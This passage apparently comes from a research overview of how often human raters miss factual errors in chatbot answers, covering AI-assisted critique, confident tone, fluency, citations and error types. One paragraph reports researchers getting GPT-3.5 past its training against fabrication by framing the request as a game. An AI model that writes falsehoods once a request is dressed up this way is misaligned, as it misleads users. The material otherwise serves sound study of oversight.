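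After the researchers had merged the results and removed false alarms, 60 of the 96 summaries had at least one inconsistency. The original freelancers had caught 58% of these faulty summaries, and the researchers, even after much discussion, had caught 43, or 72%. The freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions caught 50, but they also rejected 15 summaries that were fine. One summary that the original freelancers accepted describes a narrator who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, but in the story the narrator lures a woman to dinner to kill her and eat her heart.

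The platform also made a large difference. In a pilot, groups of four workers judged the summaries, and a summary passed if at least three accepted it. Groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the summaries and groups on Upwork passed 64%, while the researchers accepted 45%.

Huang and colleagues found similar trouble in two older collections of fact-checked claims. Their automatic checker appeared to be 84.6% accurate on SciFact, which contains scientific claims, and 82.0% accurate on Factcheck-Bench. After a review of the cases where the checker and the labels disagreed, the estimates rose to 94.7% and 93.0%. About two thirds of the checker's apparent mistakes came from wrong labels, ambiguous claims or similar problems. Not all of these were errors that raters had missed, and the review would not have caught cases where the checker and the label agreed on a wrong answer.

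Some of the extra errors that a machine reports are false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an expert review of 606 passages that an automatic verifier had flagged in answers about heart disease. The review found that 284 were true errors and that the verifier was wrong about 235. Most of the rest reflected differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. Counting all 606 as errors would make human raters look much worse than they were.

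Automatic labels can also mark correct answers as errors. Some benchmarks count an answer as false when it doesn't match a stored reference answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared such labels with human ones and found that most of the automatic labels' mistakes were correct answers marked as errors.

Search tools help model judges in some cases. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), model judges with search tools compared pairs of long factual answers and agreed with the reference labels more often than human raters did. The paper suggests that time limits and fatigue make human raters perform worse. But SAFE, an earlier system that splits an answer into facts and looks each one up on Google, reached only 55.9% accuracy on Huang and colleagues' research reports. It accepted just 41% of the supported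 claims, because the evidence for a technical claim is often spread over a whole paper and doesn't appear in a search snippet.

### A second look with and without help

In most of these rechecks, the second reader was a different person and also had suggestions to consider. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) separated these two changes. Its raters were professional translators marking errors in machine translations of news articles. That setting differs from chatbot answers, but finding errors in fluent text is similar work.

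Some translators got their own marked-up texts back without being told whose marks they were. For every 100 errors they had marked the first time, they deleted 11 and added 30 in Chinese-to-English texts, and deleted 10 and added 41 in English-to-German texts. If the second reading was right, they had first found only about 75% of the Chinese-to-English errors and 69% of the English-to-German errors. They already had the necessary skills, so they must have missed many errors through inattention or changed their minds about what counted as one. When a different translator did the second reading, the same calculation gives 56% for Chinese-to-English and 59% for English-to-German.

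To check whether translators trusted any mark already on the page, the researchers added fake error marks to one document in each language pair. Translators left 13% of them untouched in one pair and 25% in the other. A few people were responsible for much of this, including one who kept 79%. Still, the second reading seems to have improved the work overall, because separate groups of translators agreed with each other more after it than before.

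OpenAI had already tested help from a model in 2022, when Saunders and colleagues had raters criticize short summaries written to answer a question about a longer text. The raters had no time limit and were told to work long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Some also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

Raters with help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Raters found a flaw in 54% of model-written summaries without help and in 78% with it. Their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, so the flaws they had missed affected the score. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the largest group concerned content that the summary should have covered.

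For a firmer test, other raters wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for those with the model's help. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the criticisms were valid. They accepted 73% of those made without help and 71% of those made with it, so the raters weren't just approving whatever the model suggested.

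McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test on computer code in 2024. Contractors with a median of five years of Python experience reviewed ChatGPT's code after other contractors had hidden bugs in it. The reviewers could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per example, but they caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model trained to write criticisms. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

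In the same paper, CriticGPT looked for natural errors in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the criticism at hand, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers again without a criticism, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. Some of this gap may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. But the gap also suggests that a second rater working alone often overlooks the same errors as the first.

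CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people working alone did, and contractors working with it invented them less often than CriticGPT but more often than people alone. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. An early version of the critic didn't help them significantly, because it couldn't find the bugs in such code either.

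The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study gained more from newer models. Of the 143 claims with known answers, 120 were planted errors, so a specialist who rejected every claim would have been right 84% of the time. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the claims correctly, so they must have accepted at least a quarter of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round of reviewing an AI agent's arguments, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents. In the first round, the specialists corrected none of the roughly 16 judgments that both they and the agent had got wrong.

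## How confident and complex wording hides errors

In the answer about mould, the chatbot stated without hedging that bleach is a mild acid. A rater would probably have been more likely to check the same mistake if the chatbot had written "I'm not sure, but I think bleach may be a mild acid". In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested whether how confident an answer sounds changes how many errors raters report.

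### The same tasks in five tones

Five models of that period, among them Meta's Llama 2 13B and Cohere's Command, summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Some requests included an instruction, hidden from the raters, to answer in one of four tones: cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, simple with short words fit for a child, or complex with long words and technical terms. The other requests had no such instruction, so the 1,500 answers came in five tones.

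Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the answers. One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. The second marked errors and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were, and these ratings confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked. The error markers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read the request and both answers, look up facts and check each answer for seven kinds of fault.

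For comparison, the researchers labeled 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found errors in these shares of the answers:

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
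| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers did, whatever the tone of the answer. Cautious answers were three times as likely as assertive ones to contain a factual error according to the crowdworkers, but half as likely according to the researchers. Anyone who relied on the crowdworkers to choose between a cautious model and an assertive one would therefore have picked the less accurate model.

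Complex wording had a weaker effect than confident wording. Crowdworkers marked factual errors about as often in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

Tone also affected how often the crowdworkers noticed repetition, which takes no outside knowledge to spot. They found it in 1.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. With no hidden instruction, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. So confident wording may discourage people from looking things up and also make them read less critically altogether.

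### Two error rates do not give a recall

For answers written without a hidden instruction, the crowdworkers' factual error rate is 21% of the researchers' rate. This happens to equal the recall of Cecil and Freedman's raters, but it is a different quantity. Each rate only counts answers, so the pair of them can't show whether the two groups objected to the same ones. The formula given earlier for the true error rate implies that

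recall = (reported error rate / true error rate) × precision,

so the ratio equals recall only if every mark is right. If half of the crowdworkers' marks were false alarms, their recall would be about 11%.

The published rates don't show how many of the crowdworkers' marks were right, which matters most for the cautious answers. By the researchers' rate, 1,000 of these would include 125 with a factual error, and the crowdworkers would mark 71. Recall would be 48% if 60 of those marks were right, but 16% if only 20 were right and most of the rest came from people who took an uncertain tone for a sign of error. Caution might therefore help raters find errors, or it might just make them readier to report one. Recall is less uncertain for the assertive answers. A thousand of them would include 246 with an error, and the crowdworkers would mark only 22, so recall could not be above 9% even if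 every mark were right.

That ceiling is approximate, because the researchers labeled only about 60 answers in each tone. Their percentages are consistent with 12 faulty answers out of 59 with no hidden instruction, 6 out of 48 for the cautious tone and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the table is weak evidence that an assertive instruction makes a model less accurate. The crowdworkers' percentages appear to cover all the answers, roughly 300 per tone before refusals, which makes the gap between 7.1% and 2.2% more reliable.

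Individual crowdworkers probably noticed more errors than the table shows, because it uses only the most common of four judgments, or their average in a tie. If four independent raters each caught 30% of the errors, the table would show about 22%.

### Were the cautious answers simply different?

The researchers' labels are open to challenge because the researchers were not experts on the subjects of the answers and knew what they expected to find. They almost certainly noticed which answers were assertive, since an authoritative tone is easy to recognize. If they searched those answers harder, the gap would have looked wider than it was. They concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But flaws in their labels can't explain why the crowdworkers, who never saw the hidden instructions, marked so few errors in the assertive answers.

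The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their style, which also complicates the comparison. Asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of Command 52B replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be false. Crowdworkers should therefore have reported fewer errors in cautious answers, but they reported more, so a change in the true error rate doesn't explain the result.

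A general dislike of the cautious answers might explain some of this. They received the lowest overall scores, and raters who dislike an answer seem to find more kinds of fault in it. Earlier in the study, Hosking and colleagues paired some requests with answers that the same model had written for a different request. These answers should have been about as accurate as the others, but crowdworkers marked more of them as factually wrong and as self-contradictory. A few of these marks may be defensible, since a description of a kettle is in a sense false if the request was about a phone, but the raters' instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

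Overall scores did not make up for the errors that raters missed. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects. These estimates are rough because they rely on the crowdworkers' own error marks. Overall scores tracked an answer's errors more closely when raters had just checked the answer for errors.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity had a correlation of 0.53. Developers who train a model on such scores may therefore make it more assertive without meaning to. But the direction of cause is unclear, because a good answer may come across as assertive. The wording of the question adds to this uncertainty, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, and they would probably find a good answer persuasive in any tone.

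### Changing the confidence and keeping the answer

A cleaner test keeps the answer fixed and changes only how sure the model sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with 301 people recruited online, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions came from academic tests and trivia collections, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

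With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. People scored between 59% and 60%, while the models' internal probabilities, which users normally don't see, scored between 75% and 78%.

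In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's internal probability. For all three models, people trusted the answer more with each step up in confidence. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer. The extra text didn't help them judge the answers. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

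Hedging can help when it reflects the model's actual uncertainty. In the cases Steyvers and colleagues selected because the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Numerical confidence ratings can also mislead people. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment completed by 1,364 people, in which some saw only a model's answer and others also saw the model's stated confidence. Both groups ended up right about 70% of the time, but participants' average confidence was 78% when they saw only the answer and 85% when they also saw the model's confidence.

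Newer models still hedge poorly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions, each asked in a clear version and in one that left out a needed detail. About three quarters of the wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 56%, on the same scale where 50% is guessing. A rater would therefore gain almost nothing by checking hedged answers more carefully than confident ones.

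These experiments support the 2023 study's main point, that people accept more when a model sounds sure, but their design differs. Steyvers and colleagues asked for a probability and told people answering the trivia questions not to look anything up, whereas Hosking's raters marked errors and were allowed to search. *Wrong with Confidence* covers recent models but measures their wording, not readers' reactions to it. The tendency to believe a confident speaker probably doesn't depend much on which model wrote the text, but no one has measured how many errors raters of the newest models miss because of it.

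### Why easy reading feels like truth

Psychologists have a partial explanation that predates chatbots, which is that people tend to treat **processing fluency**, the feeling that information is easy to take in, as a sign of truth. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews the evidence. People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, even when they don't recognize it. In one experiment, participants heard statements and were told which were false. Later, they were still more likely to judge those false statements true than statements they had never heard.

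Features unrelated to content can have the same effect. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, 229 students judged statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. They called statements true more often when the text was in easy-to-read blue or red than when it was in green, yellow or light blue. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, compared with typically about half for repetition. In another study, people found a proverb more convincing when it rhymed.

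Relying on fluency is often sensible. Reber and Unkelbach argue from Bayes' theorem that ease of reading is a reliable cue as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. A simplified version of the reasoning also shows when the cue fails. Let *t* be the share of claims that are true, *a* the chance that a true claim reads easily, and *b* the chance that a false one does. The probability that an easy claim is true is then

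*t* × *a* / (*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*).

If half of all claims are true, and 60% of true claims but only 30% of false ones are easy to read, an easy-to-read claim has a 67% chance of being true. But if a language model writes its true and false sentences equally smoothly, that chance is just the overall share of claims that are true, here 50%. Readers may still feel that a smooth sentence is more likely to be true.

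People can unlearn the habit of treating easy-to-read statements as more likely to be true. Reber and Unkelbach describe a training session in which the easy-to-read statements were always false. Afterwards, participants judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. This suggests that feedback on smoothly written errors might teach raters to discount smoothness, although the experiment used single sentences and varied how easy they were to read by changing the color contrast.

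Fluency may also explain why complex wording had a weaker effect than assertive wording. Technical terms can make a writer sound knowledgeable, but they are also harder to read, so the two effects could partly cancel out. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in graduate school application essays with their longest synonyms. Students' support for admitting the applicant fell from 0.67 to −2.1 on a scale from −7 to 7. When Oppenheimer simplified a dissertation abstract, readers rated its author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for the original. However, these readers judged writers rather than facts, and replacing words with their longest synonyms makes text clumsier than a model's technical prose.

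A false claim that fits what people already believe may also feel easy, so they may spend less time on it. In an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with 78% of a model's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones when it gave no explanation or sources. They also spent less time on the wrong answers, an average of 53 seconds compared with 63. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded right. People don't generally prefer false answers, but they are especially likely to miss errors that match their beliefs.

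### The same text in a chat window

Fluency alone can't explain why people believe an answer, because its presentation affects how credible they find it even when the words stay the same. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants received short answers on subjects such as appendicitis, the *Titanic* and what to do on meeting a wolf. Some saw the text as an encyclopedia page, some watched a video of a chatbot typing it out, and some heard a voice assistant read it aloud.

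Half of the answers contained planted errors. Spotting some of them required no special knowledge, such as the advice to make loud noises at a wolf to avoid being noticed. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was, and the researchers compared the ratings of accurate and faulty answers. A smaller gap between these ratings means participants were worse at telling the answers apart.

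The gap was smaller for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia in both experiments. For the chatbot it was significantly smaller only in the second, so the evidence on written chat is weaker. Whether the sources were labelled ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia or left unbranded made no difference. Participants found the chatbot's text as easy to process as the encyclopedia's, but it gave them a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being, which may have made them more trusting. When asked about sources in general, they rated online encyclopedias the most trustworthy, but their lower trust in chatbots evidently didn't make them warier of the particular chatbot answers they read.

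In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health claims, as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the false claims an average of 2.17 as an article, 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. The format made no significant difference to ratings of the true claims, which averaged between 3.09 and 3.20.

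The forum result suggests that the effect isn't specific to AI. The formats also differed in more than conversational style. For example, the article had a photograph, and the forum user's name hinted at health expertise. The averages might be quite different on other subjects, because they come from only two false claims, one promoting urine therapy and the other denying that most people with high blood pressure need medication. People in both studies rated credibility and did not mark errors, so recall can't be calculated from either study. Anderl and colleagues also excluded the 44 of 600 people in their first experiment who had looked something up, which is what a careful rater would do.

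### Length, layout and citations

Public comparison sites, where visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, record people's preferences on a much larger scale. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from a French government site, covering 116 models. They estimated how each feature of an answer related to winning, after allowing for the other features and the model that wrote it.

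In this analysis, a typical difference in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and a typical difference in length with 8%. An answer with 11% higher odds would win about 53% of the time, instead of 50%, against an otherwise equal answer. Headings had a smaller association, and readability scores and average sentence length added little. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the models by at least ten places in the ranking.

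We can't tell from the votes whether presentation fooled anyone, because a longer answer may be more complete and bold text may help a reader find the point. The adjusted ranking also didn't clearly match outside tests of ability better than the raw one. Few experiments vary formatting on purpose. In one, from *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose between formatted and plain versions of 30 answers. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. Four of five LLM judges preferred formatting much more strongly, by 17 to 40 percentage points, so replacing human raters with a model could make this bias worse.

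Citations are a more direct problem for error detection, since they are supposed to help readers check claims. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search. For roughly 800 conversations, it used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same association with winning, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27, and contradicting citations had no significant association. Voters apparently rewarded the presence of a source without opening it, although answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

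In an experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search results on subjects such as vaccines and gun control to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. They added reference links to randomly chosen results and made some of the links broken or invented. Invalid links raised trust as much as genuine ones. Highlighting passages by the model's level of certainty lowered trust, even when some highlights signaled high certainty.

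People sometimes notice bad references. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants rated answers with random citations as less trustworthy than answers with valid ones, perhaps because a random source is more obviously out of place than an invented one. They trusted answers with one citation about as much as answers with five.

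## Which kinds of factual error pass most often

Some errors take much more work to catch than others, however they are worded. The table lists false statements a chatbot might make about the *Titanic* and what a rater would need to catch each one.

| Kind of error | Example | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | The *Californian* picked up the survivors. (It was the *Carpathia*.) | The fact, or a quick search |
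| Wrong number | The lifeboats had room for 1,718 people. (They had room for 1,178.) | A source that gives the figure |
| Wrong date | The ship sank in May 1912. (It sank in April.) | The fact, or a quick search |
| Invented detail | The band spent that afternoon rehearsing for a charity concert. | Enough reading to conclude that no source mentions it |
| False citation | The answer credits a claim to a history book that does not exist. | A search for the title and, if the book turns up, a look inside |
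| Reversed cause | The ship took on water because it had broken in two. (It broke because it was filling with water.) | The order of events |
| Reversed comparison | Third-class passengers were more likely to survive than first-class ones. | Survival figures for both groups |
| Misreport of the source | The user's article says the crew received six ice warnings, and the summary says they ignored six. | The article, and a careful reading of both texts |
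| Self-contradiction | The ship hit the iceberg at 11:40 p.m., sank at 2:20 a.m. and stayed afloat for five hours. | The answer itself and some arithmetic |

The same error can often be classified in more than one way. Suppose a basketball report says that Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds, when those figures belong to Solomon Hill. The sentence has one wrong name or two wrong numbers, depending on how the rater corrects it. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, told their annotators to choose the correction that counted the fewest errors, which here is changing the name. A different rule would have changed the count of each kind.

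The best way to compare kinds of error would be to plant every kind in the same set of chatbot answers and count how many of each raters catch. The closest experiments each lack part of this design.

### Minor and major falsehoods

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) compared subtle falsehoods with blatant ones. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and checked the answers against other sources. They then had the model write two false versions of each answer. To get around its training against making things up, they told it that they were playing a game. One question was what color the sun is when viewed from space. The true answer was white, the minor falsehood was pale violet, and the major one was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies had kept the color secret.

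Two models then checked that neither false version implied the true answer. This test is weak because a correct answer on a slightly different point could also pass. The researchers used 54 of the remaining questions.

The 419 participants, recruited online, each saw six true answers, six minor falsehoods and six major ones, each answering a different question. They rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

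| Version | Rating without warning | Rating with warning | Detected without warning | Detected with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Minor falsehood | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major falsehood | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

Across both groups, true answers received an average rating of 3.99, minor falsehoods 3.21 and major ones 2.43. Participants detected 29% of the minor falsehoods and 53% of the major ones, and recognized 72% of the true answers as accurate. These rates presumably don't count ratings at the midpoint, so a participant who gave a minor falsehood a 3 would have missed it without approving it. Still, participants clicked "like" on 52% of the minor falsehoods, compared with 71% of the true answers.

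The warning lowered the ratings of false answers and left those of true answers almost unchanged. The rating gap between true answers and minor falsehoods grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points, so participants became better at telling them apart. But even with the warning, they missed about two thirds of the minor falsehoods, and the warning did not significantly change how often they liked or shared false answers.

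The major falsehoods also sound like conspiracy theories, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between minor and major falsehoods comes from the facts themselves. When asked why they had judged answers false, 71% of participants mentioned unverifiable claims, and 58% each mentioned logical errors and a lack of common sense. A minor error such as a swapped ship's name gives readers none of these clues.

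The detection rates may also not carry over to paid rating work. Two thirds of the answers were false, so participants had more reason to expect errors than most raters do. But the median participant finished the session in about 16 minutes, or less than a minute per answer, and a rater with time to search could do better.

### Planted errors with difficulty grades from a model

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, did vary the kind of error. They wanted to know whether models can use corrections from users, and for this they needed answers with known faults. They started from answers that OpenAI's o3 model had given to 500 hard requests, mainly about programming, mathematics and logic, and to 250 creative-writing requests. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then corrupted each answer in four ways, with as few changes as possible:

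- An **entity swap** replaces a name, number or other key item with a related one, such as one programming library with another.
- A **causality inversion** swaps cause and effect. "High inflation forced the central bank to raise interest rates" becomes a claim that the higher rates forced the inflation.
- An **operator reversal** flips a logical relationship, so that an installation goes ahead only if the user is *not* an administrator.
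- An **omission** deletes something essential.

Gemini also graded how hard each error would be for a general reader to spot, as low, medium or high. The researchers did not test these guesses against human detection rates.

People checked 96 of the corrupted answers, but only to see whether the change had made the answer wrong. The change made 92% of the 64 technical answers wrong and 59% of the 32 creative ones, so the main results use only the technical requests. The researchers also tried having people compare pairs of whole answers, but gave up on doing this at scale because annotators struggled to keep track of small details in such long answers and the topics required expertise in many fields.

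The models repaired the four kinds of error at similar rates. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve a corrupted technical answer, without any hint that it contained an error, it repaired between 85% and 89% of the errors of each kind. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, repaired between 47% and 53%. It did slightly better on reversed causes than on the other kinds, though reversed causes might seem the hardest to notice because every word in the sentence still fits the topic.

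### Radiologists proofreading reports

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives human detection rates by kind of error. Twelve radiologists proofread 100 Chinese reports, each of which described the images and then gave a conclusion. Half of the reports contained one or two planted errors. The radiologists worked in two groups of six with the same mix of experience. The second group was compared with a model that had first been given six example reports, and the radiologists in that group may have seen the examples too.

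Adding up the readers' individual results gives these detection rates:

| Planted error | Number planted | First six readers | Second six readers | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right (or similar) confused | 18 | 61% | 85% | 73% |
| Misspelling | 14 | 61% | 69% | 65% |
| Wrong word or phrase | 8 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Omission | 12 | 61% | 63% | 62% |
| Dates, units, numbering and similar | 12 | 47% | 63% | 55% |

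Side confusions appear to be the easiest to catch, though this difference comes entirely from the second group of readers. The first six readers caught side confusions, misspellings, wrong words and omissions at nearly the same rate. In the study's example of a side confusion, a bone fragment is beside the left little finger in the description and beside the right one in the conclusion, so a reader can catch the error by comparing two sentences.

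Errors in dates, units and numbering passed most often, mainly because the four trainees caught only 23% of them. The four most senior readers caught 77%. Some of these errors contradicted another part of the same report, such as a liver lesion that measures 1.2 cm in the description and 1.2 mm in the conclusion. Contradictions within a report are therefore not always easy to see, and a single letter in a unit may be easier to overlook than the word "left".

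Shen and colleagues call their comparisons between kinds of error exploratory because the numbers are small. For wrong words, 12 readers and eight errors gave only 96 judgments. Even if all judgments were independent, a standard test would need about 290 of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 20% from one of 30%. The readers were also radiologists proofreading short, formulaic reports, not raters reading chatbot answers on unfamiliar subjects.

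### What the errors were like and how often raters missed them

For natural errors, researchers more often report how common each kind is than how often raters catch it. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts and fact-checkers categorized the comments that the first-pass raters and the LLM judge had made on the disputed passages. The table shows the share of passages with at least one comment in each category.

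| Subject of comment | Medical experts: error (692 passages) | Medical experts: no error (120) | Fact-checkers: error (596) | Fact-checkers: no error (172) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 21% | 9% | 20% | 14% |
| Numbers | 15% | 4% | 21% | 6% |
| Other medical information | 51% | 21% | 64% | 38% |
| Missing information | 22% | 12% | 18% | 33% |
| Clarity | 40% | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Other | 16% | 44% | 6% | 12% |

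The columns add up to more than 100% because a passage can have comments in several categories. The categories describe the raters' comments, not the confirmed errors. For example, a passage with a wrong dose would count under citations if one rater complained about its references, even if the references were fine.

The table does not show which kinds raters missed most. To see why, take the earlier example of 400 errors of which a rater misses 316, and suppose that 80 of the 400 are false citations. Citations then make up 20% of the errors. The rater might miss 76 of them, a miss rate of 95%, or only 20, a miss rate of 25%, and the 20% share would be the same. Finding the miss rate also requires the mix among the missed errors:

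miss rate of a kind = overall miss rate × (its share of missed errors / its share of all errors).

Newspaper corrections show which errors got past editors, but not how many of each kind the editors caught. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted 234 corrections printed by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, and counted 121 wrong words, 79 wrong numbers and 30 errors that affected a whole phrase. Editors might still be better at catching wrong words than wrong numbers, if the drafts contained far more wrong words.

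Cecil and Freedman also break down the comments by who made them, which gives a hint about relative miss rates. The raters together made 618 comments and the judge made 592. About 31% of the raters' comments were about other medical information, compared with 48% of the judge's. Citations made up about 27% of the raters' comments and 16% of the judge's, and the shares for numbers were nearly equal. So compared with the judge, raters seem to have overlooked ordinary medical claims more than bad references, even though their guidelines did not require them to verify references.

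The recheck of MedExpert, a dataset of answers about pregnancy and mental health, showed a similar pattern. Of the 51 confirmed errors that its human annotators had missed, 55% involved other medical information, compared with 31% of the 32 that only the annotators had caught.

This evidence is indirect. Some of the judge's comments were wrong, and if the judge is poor at spotting false citations, the raters will look good at spotting them. The judge was also instructed to check names, acronyms and numbers, which may have led it to comment on numbers more often.

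### Marking every error in a text

Span annotation studies, in which people mark the exact words that are wrong, should be the best source on how often raters miss each kind of error. The studies on data reports give detailed counts of errors, but not how many of each kind a rater misses.

Thomson and Reiter had three crowdworkers mark errors in 21 basketball stories that language systems had written from game statistics. The stories averaged 289 words, and the workers' combined marks gave 418 errors, about 20 per story. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 other wrong words. Another 19 were context errors, which are literally true but misleading. One example says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies and that "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas scored those points for the other team.

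To qualify, a worker had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test story. Of the 18 people who took the test, ten made no effort. Four of the other eight passed, and four missed more than 30% of the errors, even though finding errors was their whole task. Results for each kind of error would have been useful, but the paper gives only the pass mark.

A follow-up with 60 stories shows that errors of one kind, such as wrong numbers, can differ greatly in how hard they are to check, so a single miss rate for them would combine easy and hard cases. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, distinguish numbers that a system copied wrongly from numbers that it calculated wrongly. A reader can check a player's points in one table cell, but has to add the scores for two quarters to check the half-time score. Checking a player's season average to date requires data from every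 earlier game. The instructions limited annotators to four earlier games, so they marked such claims as impossible to check.

Raters may also notice a problem but put it in the wrong category. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 108 marks made by screened crowdworkers on weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. They judged 49 correct and 31 incorrect. In another 17, the worker had mislabeled a real problem. The workers averaged about two minutes per text of roughly 118 words. At the pace of the basketball study, where a story took 20 to 30 minutes, a text that long would have taken at least eight minutes.

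Misreports of a source are harder to judge when the source is long. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowdworkers compared short highlights with the longer descriptions they were based on and marked errors. Experts reviewed a sample of these marks and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspected that workers had marked information as an error when they could not quickly find it in the source. Raters who instead trusted whatever they could not find would miss errors.

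Automatic detectors can't replace this missing human data, because the errors they miss most often differ from one setting to another. *MedFabric* (2026) reports that one detector of false medical statements caught 82% of reversed directions and comparisons, 76% of altered numbers and doses, and only 59% of negation flips, which change a claim into its opposite. But in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), neither of the two models reviewing scientific manuscripts caught any reversed trends. One also missed nearly all the numerical contradictions, which were among the errors the other caught most often.

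### A partial ranking

The best-supported ranking is that subtle falsehoods pass more often than blatant ones. Nahar and colleagues compared both on the same questions and found a large difference, with and without a warning. But we can infer little from this about the kinds in the table above, because almost any of them can be subtle or blatant. For example, "the *Californian* picked up the survivors" would fool many more people than "a submarine picked up the survivors".

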